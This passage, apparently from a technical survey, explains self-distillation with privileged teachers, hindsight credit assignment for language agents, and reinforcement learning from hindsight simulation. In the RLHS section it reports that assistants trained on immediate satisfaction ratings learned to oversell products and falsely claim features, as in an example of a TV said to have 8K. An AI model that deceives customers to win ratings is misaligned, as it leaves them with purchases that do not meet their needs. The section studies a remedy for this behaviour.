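| 1.7B | 57.4% | 63.1% | +5.7 |
| 4B | 73.7% | 74.3% | +0.7 |
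| 8B | 80.5% | 79.3% | −1.2 |

Only the improvement at 1.7B was reliable. These figures measure the quality of the teacher's preferences, not the effect of training on them, but they fit the pattern of gains that shrink as models get larger.

### Fewer second thoughts

When a model writes "wait" or "let me check", it is doing something like reading the map. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten such words, including "maybe", "hmm" and "actually". They gave a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 problems that it solved only some of the time, with varying amounts of help:

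| Shown to the model | Correct | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The shorter responses don't account for the whole drop, since the words also fell from 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

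Kim and colleagues then trained the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model scored 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. Self-distillation on the student's own attempts also lowered the AIME score, by about 40%, when the teacher had the full solution.

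The two sets of responses also differ greatly in length, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the lost expressions of doubt caused the damage. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a penalty on the ten words to ordinary GRPO. Performance fell, but by less than under self-distillation. An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), used no hidden answer. It told models to reason without expressing doubt and trained them on 800 of their own correct responses. A 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 43.3% on the same AIME (from 24 problems to 13). Losing the habit of doubt therefore seems to be enough to harm performance, however the model loses it.

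In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied five models that write long reasoning, with checks and changes of direction, before they answer. Self-distillation with full solutions lowered every model's average score on three competition benchmarks. The relative losses ranged from about 1% to 17%, with the largest for Qwen3-1.7B, which fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

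Comparing different teachers for that same student helps isolate the cause. An 8B teacher that saw only the problem raised the student's score to 39.2%, but the same teacher lowered it to 35.0% when it also saw the solution. Training with the first teacher also used the teacher's probabilities and limited attempts to 4,096 tokens, so neither was harmful in itself.

The teacher's preferences changed most at what Kaur and colleagues call forks, positions where no next token has a probability above 25%. With the full solution in the prompt, the share of positions in a typical attempt that were forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. The 8B teacher also discouraged words that begin a reconsideration, although it had encouraged them when it saw only the problem.

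The damage depended on how many tokens the models could use per answer. With up to about 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With 32,000 or more, they lost much of the benefit of longer reasoning. A developer who needs short answers might accept that loss.

### Where the method improves models

The averaged teacher is harmless if the hidden context is the same every time. If the prize is always behind the third door, all the teachers agree, the part of the loss that training can't remove is zero, and reading the map wastes a step. Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation for why self-distillation beat GRPO in chemistry but made the model worse at maths. The chemistry data had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the same types appeared in the test. A coding benchmark where self-distillation did well had only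 131 problems, all used for both training and testing. The maths model was trained on about 14,000 varied problems and then tested on new ones.

One experiment tested this by varying the number of maths problems in training. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. Performance on unseen problems fell most with the small sets, so a high training score can hide the loss.

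Self-distillation has also improved results on new competition problems. Zhao and colleagues matched GRPO on competition mathematics with far fewer generated tokens. Hossain and colleagues measured a 3.05-point gain for a 1.7B model, compared with 0.6 points for GRPO. Kaur and colleagues found a loss of 6.4 points for the same model on the same three benchmarks, but they used a different recipe. Hossain and colleagues followed the original recipe, which stops each attempt at 1,024 tokens. They trained for 100 steps and chose among checkpoints saved every 20 steps. Kaur and colleagues used attempts up to four times as long, a full pass over 15,000 problems and a different measure of divergence.

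*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, since its findings suggest that a short training run could help a model that a longer run would harm. In tests on models of up to eight billion parameters, scores generally fell as training went on, and longer attempts also tended to hurt performance. The gains were modest and limited to particular models and settings, such as short attempts.

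Even when a student really improves, the gain may not come from showing the teacher the solution. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a separate block of reasoning before the answer. Qiu and Agarwal got their largest lasting gains when the teacher scored with thinking on and the student wrote and took the test with it off. When they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, students scored higher after 100 steps than those whose teachers had it, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, although the first difference could be noise. The students were mostly learning to reason as the model already could with thinking on. In a similar control by Li and colleagues, training with thinking off and testing with it on raised the average score from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution, and to 55.4% when it didn't.

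### Turning teacher and student into a preference pair

The privileged teacher can also produce preference pairs. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, have the teacher write a response with the extra context and the student write one without it. The teacher's response is always the preferred one. The loss is that of DPO, except that the teacher replaces the original model as the reference policy:

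$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the teacher's response and $y^-$ is the student's. Yu and colleagues use this loss because, they argue, copying the teacher treats all its responses as equally worth copying. They aim instead for a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{teach}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which stays close to the teacher but favours its responses with a higher reward $r$. They report the best average results among comparable methods on mathematics and tool use, and more stable training than earlier forms of self-distillation.

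The weak point is that the procedure never measures $r$. The label records only whether the teacher or the student wrote each response. If the student had the same information as the teacher and came to match it exactly, both would be equally likely to have written any given response, so the updates for and against responses would cancel on average. Training can therefore settle on the teacher itself, the target of ordinary self-distillation, rather than the improved version in the derivation.

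In the four-door task, the labels can also reject a successful response. If the student reads the map and opens the third door, and the teacher opens it without reading the map, both find the prize, but the student's response is still the rejected one. Pairs built this way can never favour reading the map. A developer could avoid this by checking both responses and dropping pairs in which both succeed, as in ranking by outcome.

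### Weaker hints

One remedy is to show the teacher less. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the field up to August 2026 and propose a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student could reconstruct it when acting. In the doors example, a teacher given the hint "the map shows the way" would read the map, which the student can copy, but a teacher given the hint "the third door" would not read the map.

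Robert and Qader describe a comparison of five kinds of hint that supports the rule. On an exam benchmark, students scored 71.3% when the teacher had step-by-step hints, 63.0% when it had no hint and 59.5% when it had the final answer. But in that experiment a strong model taught a weaker one, and which hints are riskiest is less clear in self-distillation. Robert and Qader rank the bare answer as the riskiest hint, but Kaur and colleagues found that it did less damage than a full solution and left the model close to where it started.

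Another option is to mix two teachers. One method in the review shows the first teacher only the first half of a solution and the second teacher all of it. The student's target is the first teacher's distribution moved 60% of the way toward the second's. This reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%. In the door task, a teacher without the secret might read the map 90% of the time, while one with the secret never would. A student that matches the mixture would read it 36% of the time and succeed in 52% of attempts, which is better than guessing but far below the 92.5% success rate of the teacher without the secret.

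### Critiques and successful attempts

The teacher may also need a chance to look for the mistake. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, marked the errors in failed attempts and measured how the teacher's probabilities changed. When the teacher was given the reference solution, its probabilities barely changed more at the errors than elsewhere. The researchers then had a model read the same solution and write a critique that quoted the faulty sentences and explained what was wrong. They added this critique to the teacher's prompt.

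When given a critique instead of the solution, the teacher reacted at the errors. On logic puzzles, its most likely token after an error was a self-correcting word such as "Wait" 23.9% of the time with a critique and 4.9% with the solution. The quality of the critic matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of the failed attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18% to 21% of its own. Maniparambil and colleagues mainly measured the signal and reported only initial training results. A separate training study in Robert and Qader's review found that critiques beat reference solutions by 5.3 points.

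A critique can still reveal the hidden fact. "You should have read the map" is advice the student can use on its next attempt, but "you should have opened the third door" restates that fact.

Hossain and colleagues' method, OASIS, has the student make eight attempts at each problem and trains on the shortest one that reaches the correct answer. Instead of a written solution, the teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually an unsuccessful one. This raised the average score by 3.6 points at 1.7B, 3.8 at 4B and 3.2 at 8B, so the gain was similar across the three sizes. However, the larger models had only one training run each, and the method has to generate many more attempts.

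Selecting successful attempts wouldn't be enough in the door task without also changing what the teacher is shown. A teacher still shown the correct door would give the first step towards the map almost no probability, even in an attempt that went on to find the prize.

### Limits on drift

*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) still gives the teacher the full solution but limits how far this can move the student. Its method, GeoSD, replaces the KL divergence with a loss that weights each token by $\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. A token with a high probability under the teacher therefore has little influence if the student gives it a very low one. A second term penalises the student for moving away from a recent copy of itself, which GeoSD replaces periodically.

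They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on competition problems, with ten runs for each method. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

| Method | New problems from the training source | Other maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Forward KL | 84.1% | 43.8% |
| Reverse KL | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| GRPO | 80.9% | 53.6% |
| GeoSD | 82.7% | 60.5% |

Reverse KL was hardly better than forward KL on the other benchmarks, despite its advantage in the door example. GeoSD kept nearly all of the gain on familiar problems and, across the three models, raised the average on the other benchmarks by 5.7 to 8.6 points, whereas forward KL lowered it by 4.6 to 8.1. Weakening or shortening the forward KL training recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced the gains on familiar problems.

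This is good evidence that slower, more selective copying helps, at least in mathematics, but the teacher still doesn't need to read the map. With the more realistic door teacher, the student that minimises GeoSD's matching loss reads the map about 3% of the time, compared with 1% under forward KL. The penalty on movement slows the approach to that point, but it doesn't hold the student to its original behaviour, because the program keeps replacing the copy. A student that already reads the map would keep doing so for longer, but the teacher still wouldn't teach the habit to a student that lacked it.

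## Scoring each action again once its outcome is known

A finished run can also help show which of the agent's own actions led to its result. If an agent buys the right shirt after 15 steps, GRPO reinforces all 15 equally, including the mistaken ones. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which steps led to the result.

### An action's probability before and after the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities. The first, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The second, $h(a\mid s,y)$, is how often it had taken that action in the runs that went on to reach outcome $y$. By Bayes' rule,

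$$\frac{h(a\mid s,y)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(y\mid s,a)}{P(y\mid s)}$$

so the ratio is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely.

Suppose an agent takes an action in half of its runs, and succeeds in 80% of the runs with the action and 40% of those without it. Out of 100 runs, 40 succeed with the action and 20 without it, so the action's probability given success is 40/60, or 67%. Dividing this by the action's original probability of 50% gives a ratio of 1.33. If the agent instead succeeds 60% of the time either way, the action's probability given success is still 50% and the ratio is 1. The action gets no credit in this case because success depends on luck or on other steps.

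The ratio leads to a formula for the action's value:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,R_k\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $R_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later in state $s_k$, and $h_k$ is the hindsight probability for that state. The average covers all runs from state $s$, whichever action the agent took. In the first case, 60% of runs succeed, and 0.6 × 1.33 gives 0.8, the action's true success rate. For the alternative, 0.6 × 0.67 gives 0.4. Each success therefore improves the estimates for both actions.

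The formula also gives the correct value for the gamble that wins nine comparisons in ten. If the agent gambles half the time, 45% of all runs pay 2 and 5% pay −100. Either payoff is possible only if the agent gambled, so the ratio is 2 and the value is 0.45 × 2 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 × 100 = −8.2, the gamble's true average. The formula credits gathering information too. If an agent in the four-door task reads the map half the time, it has read the map in 80% of the runs that find the prize, so the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

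These results need accurate hindsight probabilities, but *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that a developer usually has to estimate them. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a network to predict the action from the state and the outcome. With few runs, luck can distort the estimates. If two equally good actions happen to succeed in seven and five runs out of ten each, the first one's estimated probability given success is 58% instead of 50%. More runs correct this. Learning these probabilities efficiently from limited data was still an open question in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

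Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on small tasks designed to make credit assignment hard. In one, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's. The rewards in the two states average 1 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single high reward is weak evidence of which action was better. The agent learned faster with hindsight credit than with a standard policy-gradient method, which reinforces actions according to the rewards that follow them. When the agent couldn't see which state it had reached, conditioning on the state stopped helping, but conditioning on the total reward still worked.

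### RELACE and the final observation

A language agent can write so many different actions that counting them is impractical. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use the agent's own language model to estimate the second probability:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task.
2. For each action in a finished attempt, a program writes a second prompt. It keeps the history up to that point but replaces the task with an instruction to reach the attempt's final observation, such as the last web page.
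3. The model calculates the probability of the recorded action under both prompts, without writing anything new. Each score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which adjusts for length.
4. The program divides the second score by the first, then by the average ratio in that attempt. It limits the resulting weight to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. It multiplies the discounted final reward by this weight, averages the result with that of the next step, and compares it with the results for other actions taken in nearly the same state.

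RELACE adds the result of this comparison to the usual GRPO signal for the whole attempt. If the attempt succeeded, RELACE discards any negative result, so a wasted step in a successful attempt gets no extra penalty.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks. The table compares the models' success rates with published results for other methods. GiGPO also compares actions taken in the same state, GraphGPO builds a graph of the states visited, and HCAPO is an earlier hindsight method that leaves out the original probability.

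| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 73.8% | 94.3% | 78.4% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 78.7% | 95.3% | 80.3% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 82.3% |

RELACE has the highest average in every column, though its lead over GraphGPO on WebShop at 1.5B is smaller than the variation between training runs. Rescoring took only 8% of the training time.

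An ablation on WebShop supports using a ratio. The full method had a success rate of 79.4%. Weighting rewards by the hindsight score alone lowered it to 75.8%. Applying the weight to an action but not to the actions it was compared with lowered it to 60.9%.

RELACE's lead over GiGPO may come partly from its steeper discounting, not only from hindsight. RELACE multiplies the reward by 0.6 per step, while GiGPO uses 0.95. A success that comes one step sooner therefore counts 1.67 times as much in RELACE's comparison, which is a larger effect than the hindsight weight can produce across its whole range.

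RELACE also differs from the original formula in which runs it uses. Harutyunyan and colleagues average the ratio times the reward over all runs, but RELACE averages it only over runs where the agent took the action. Even with exact probabilities, this can favour a gamble. Suppose an agent uses three actions equally often. Two always succeed and end on the same confirmation page. The third succeeds 60% of the time, and when it does, it ends on a page of its own. Either safe action could have led to the shared page, so the ratio for each is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. Only the gamble leads to the other page, so its ratio is 1/(1/3) = 3. RELACE therefore gives each safe action an average of 1.5 and the gamble 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, whereas the original formula gives the correct values of 1 and 0.6.

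The limits on the weight prevent this mistake. In runs of equal length, the gamble would average at most 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and a safe action at least 0.8. But the weight could still reverse the ranking of two actions if their success rates differ by a factor of less than 1.5.

### Hindsight after every step

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, show the model what happened immediately after each action instead of how the run ended. Their method, TRIAL, keeps the original task in the prompt and adds a line such as "You pick up apple 1 from cabinet 1." The model then rescores the response it had already written. For each token, the signal is

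$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{history, result})}{\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{history})}$$

limited to between −2 and 2, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update and $\pi$ the model being trained. Training makes the token more likely if $\Delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

TRIAL also gives more weight to the turns where the result changed the probabilities most. Each turn's weight is the average size of $\Delta$ in that turn divided by the average for the whole run. Three equally long turns with averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. GRPO still trains on the final reward, and the size of its loss caps the hindsight loss.

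The method improved on GRPO in all eight comparisons across two models and two benchmarks. Two ablations with Qwen3-1.7B tested the weights, one by giving every turn a weight of 1 and the other by shuffling the weights among the turns of a run.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.4% | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| Equal weights | 62.8% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
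| Shuffled weights | 56.8% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| TRIAL | 75.2% | 68.6% | 68.7% |

Hindsight with equal weights helped on WebShop but not on ALFWorld, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing which turns to emphasise. The evidence is stronger for WebShop, which had 500 test tasks. On ALFWorld, TRIAL's lead over shuffled weights was three games out of 140 in familiar rooms and six out of 134 in new ones. Each method had only one training run.

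The hindsight term doesn't include the reward, so if the model's second probability were exact, the term would favour actions that are easy to identify from their results, whether those results are good or bad. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. The average of $\Delta$ is 0.081 for the better action and 0.092 for the worse one, because failure is strong evidence that the agent took the worse action. Only the GRPO term would clearly favour the better action.

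In practice, the model's input also includes the task, so the model may lower the probability of an action that led to "Nothing happens". TRIAL may therefore work because the model judges whether a result was useful, not because it calculates a posterior (a probability updated on new evidence). Luck could also affect this judgement. If an agent opens the first of ten cabinets and finds a mug, the action may score higher than if the cabinet had been empty, although the agent made the same choice. Over many rooms, these effects should balance out only if the model estimates the odds accurately. Zheng and colleagues don't test this, but they say that the size of $\Delta$ doesn't measure how much a turn caused the final reward.

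### Whether a prompted model gives the posterior

RELACE's second score measures how likely the agent would be to take an action if it were trying to end up where it did. That also differs from a posterior, which is the chance that the agent took the action, given where it ended up. In the door task, the true probability that the agent read the map rises from 50% to 80% once we know it found the prize behind the third door. But a model instructed to reach the third door doesn't need the map, so its score for reading it would probably fall, as it does for a teacher that has seen the answer.

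RELACE's use of the reward limits the harm. Agents that read the map succeed four times as often as those that guess, and the hindsight weights can change the comparison by a factor of at most 1.5. The danger is greater when gathering information only slightly improves the chance of success, especially as the strong discount also penalises the extra step.

RELACE's training log gives more direct evidence that the scores aren't posteriors. If they were, learning the outcome would on average raise the probability of the actions the agent took, or leave it unchanged, because those actions helped to produce the outcome. In the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the average score was 0.92 under the original prompt and 0.28 under the hindsight prompt. In the last 50, the averages were 0.92 and 0.69. These are averages per token, so the comparison isn't exact, but a drop this large must come mostly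 from the change of prompt. Dividing by the run's average ratio removes the part of the drop that all its actions share. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the scores as practical proxies and don't claim that the resulting estimates are unbiased.

### Hindsight bias in language models

Rescoring could also add hindsight bias if language models judge known outcomes as people do. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases, including hindsight bias. Each of the 30,000 tests compared a model's answers to two versions of a management decision, one with a detail meant to trigger the bias. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models, which are all now more than two years old.

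Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer language models in a preregistered study that included 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated how likely each outcome was without knowing what happened. In separate conversations, Jhang told them that one outcome had occurred and asked for the probability they would have predicted from the situation alone. In one version of this prompt, Jhang also told them to set the outcome aside.

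With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the known outcome a lower probability than they had in foresight. This is the opposite of hindsight bias in people, for whom such an instruction hardly helped. Leaving out the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and Flash's, at its high reasoning setting, by 0.9. Flash's estimates had been about four points below foresight, so they would still have been about three points below it. Jhang doesn't identify the cause, and the models may have seen the situations in training.

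So current models don't simply repeat the human bias, but don't reliably recover their earlier estimates either. Their answers also depend on the form of the question. Jhang told models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points and lowered Sonnet's by 4.2. None of these tests asked for the probability of an action given its outcome, which is what RELACE and TRIAL need.

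Luck has a clearer effect when a model writes advice about what to do next. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools in 256 invented tasks. A log of past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool.

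The new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much larger when the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent, but in those cases avoiding a tool that had just failed could be reasonable. The effect also varied by model and was small for the Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Nakayashiki then added an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, which lowered the rate to 7.5%. A different prompt, which used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The original prompt asked for lessons from a failure, which assumes there is a lesson to learn. For a developer who has a model explain or rescore failures, a neutral question looks more promising than an instruction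 to disregard the outcome, though the neutral prompt changed two things at once.

### Averaging over possible futures

Hindsight Preference Learning, a method by Gao and colleagues, also uses the future to score an action, but then averages over what could have happened. They compare the problem to buying a lottery ticket, which is a good decision if the buyer knows the ticket will win, but not a good general rule.

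The method has three stages. First, one network compresses the steps that followed each action into a short code $z$, and a second network, $f$, learns which codes tend to follow each state and action. Next, a reward model trains on preference pairs with the code as an extra input, so it can give the same action a high reward before a good ending and a low one before a bad ending. Finally, the method removes the code by averaging:

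$$r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a\mid z)\big]$$

The network $f$ receives only the state and the action, which the agent also has when it acts (foresight information). The averaged reward is therefore the same whether a particular run was lucky or unlucky.

In Gao and colleagues' example of a risky and a safe action, suppose the reward model gives the risky action +1 when it ends well and −1 when it ends badly, and gives the safe action 0. Three-fifths of the labeled risky runs ended well, so averaging over them would give +0.2 and favour the risky action. Averaging over the unlabeled runs, which end well at the true rate of 10%, would give −0.8. The rewards are the same, but the second average uses the right odds. Selecting runs by their outcome distorts those odds, which is why return-conditioned imitation fails the test in Theorem 2.1.

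Gao and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. In a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, with human demonstrations as the unlabeled data, the method scored 70.9 and a standard reward model scored 14.1. On one walking task the method scored slightly lower, 64.1 against 69.5. It did better on most tasks when the labeled and unlabeled runs came from different policies. These simulators involve little chance, so the results mainly show better credit assignment rather than resistance to luck.

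Averaging weights each outcome by how often it occurs, but it doesn't correct errors in how good or bad each outcome is scored. The preference labels for the gamble that wins nine comparisons in ten don't include the size of the loss, so the reward model could again learn +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for the sure payment. The gamble's average score would then be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the method would favour the gamble however large the loss.

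The average also depends on what the agent that collected the unlabeled runs did after the action. If it read the map in the door task but then opened a door at random, reading the map would lead to the prize no more often than guessing. The method would assign no benefit to reading the map until the data included runs by an agent that used the map to choose a door.

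## Advice rated after its consequences are shown

Showing raters what a piece of advice led to can remove an error from the training data. Customers usually rate a shopping chatbot at the end of the chat, before they have received anything. Their ratings therefore depend on what they expect, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by overselling the product.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants on immediate ratings of their advice. Satisfaction rose, but customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the customer's decision and its result before asking for the rating.

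### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation ends at time $k$ and the customer then acts for $N$ more steps. What the customer gets out of it is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ the customer's action, $r$ the value of the result to the customer, and $\gamma$ the discount on later results. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average of $U$ when the world is in state $s$ and the customer leaves the conversation in state of mind $z$. The two ways of valuing the advice are

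$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the customer's belief about the world after the conversation, and $P^W$ is the probability distribution given by a separate world model. Both formulas include $b$ because it determines what the customer buys, but it also determines how good the purchase looks only in the foresight value.

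For example, a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution, and a cheap model has a 20% chance of having it. A TV with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a TV without it −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant says the TV has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the assistant says the TV probably lacks 8K, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Training therefore rewards the false claim if it uses foresight values and the honest answer if it uses hindsight values.

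This works only if the simulated result doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product. If the world model's prompt includes the conversation, the model may generate an outcome that fits the false claim, such as a customer enjoying a film in 8K, and the claim would earn a good rating again. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the conversation out of that prompt. The assistant's words can still influence the customer's actions without changing the TV's features.

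### The shopping experiments

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and several generations old. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two stores, decided what to buy in each, and chose the store with the better service. This produced 11,000 preference pairs for each assistant, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Another 1,200 scenarios served as the test set.

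Each product had eight features, and its description could confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask. Liang and colleagues also built versions of the task for choosing restaurants and online courses.

The study compared three kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the customer chose between the stores right after the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer learned whether the purchased item had the required feature before choosing between the stores. With full hindsight, the customer also learned about the items not purchased.

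True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. If the item has the feature, utility is 1, unless the customer also wants a low price, in which case utility is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Satisfaction ratings from one to five are rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

The first version of Liang and colleagues' paper gives these results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Unlike DPO, PPO trains on new responses scored by a reward model fitted to the pairs.

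| Feedback | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, the average rating was close to five out of five. If every customer had bought something and price hadn't mattered, a utility of −0.71 would mean that only about 15% got the feature they needed. PPO did more harm than DPO here, perhaps because it keeps generating new responses and can find more ways to get a high score from the reward model. SimPO, another method that trains directly on pairs, gave a utility of −0.49 with immediate feedback and 0.16 with partial hindsight.

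In one example, a customer wants the cheapest of three TVs with 8K resolution. Two have confirmed 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the description of the third, at $1,010, doesn't give the resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 TV had 8K, while the one trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 TV.

The effects also reached tasks unrelated to shopping. Liang and colleagues report that immediate feedback made models less truthful on TruthfulQA, where a model chooses between a true and a false answer, while hindsight made them more truthful. On the question-answering part of TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 41% to 38% after training on immediate feedback and rose to 52% after training with hindsight. On HaluEval, which asks a model whether an answer contains invented facts, accuracy on question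 answering fell from 57% to 50%, the level of random guessing, with immediate feedback, but barely changed, at 58%, with hindsight.

### Tests with people

A language model simulated the customers, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the item met their needs. Buyers could then return it.

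| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same first ratings, so a company that collected only those would see no difference between the assistants. The first rating was correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other assistant.

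These differences are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the study tested a small number of prewritten assistant answers, across ten shopping scenarios, on many people. The gap in utility is large enough that its direction is probably right, but adding scenarios would reduce the uncertainty more than adding participants.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of stores. The majority agreed with the simulated customer's preference for every pair, and the simulated purchases matched people's purchases 95% of the time. This supports using a language model as the customer in this task, though the evidence again comes from ten scenarios.

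The improvement in these comparisons may come from giving the rater more information about the product, not specifically from waiting for the result. In this task, the result of a purchase is a fact from the product description that the customer couldn't see. A rater who read the description before giving an immediate rating could catch the same false claims.

### Honest advice that turns out badly

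Chance plays little part in these experiments because a product's description doesn't change after the sale, but it plays a larger part in most advice. An honest assistant might say that a TV probably has 8K, and the customer might buy it and find that it doesn't. Outcome bias would then lower the assistant's rating even though the advice was sound.

Some of this averages out, because the same advice also gets good ratings when the TV does have 8K. However, preference pairs can still favour the worse purchase, as with the gamble that wins nine comparisons in ten. In the example with three TVs, suppose that 80% of TVs with an unspecified resolution turn out to have 8K, and that the rater prefers the store whose sale had the higher utility:

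| | $1,010 TV has 8K (80%) | It doesn't (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $1,010 TV | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Buy the $1,438 TV | 0.70 | 1 | 0.76 |

The confirmed TV is the better purchase on average, but the unconfirmed one is preferred in 80% of the pairs. The unconfirmed TV is preferred in most pairs whenever its chance of having 8K is above 50%, although it is the better purchase only above 87%. A developer could avoid this by simulating many results for each purchase and comparing the average utilities.

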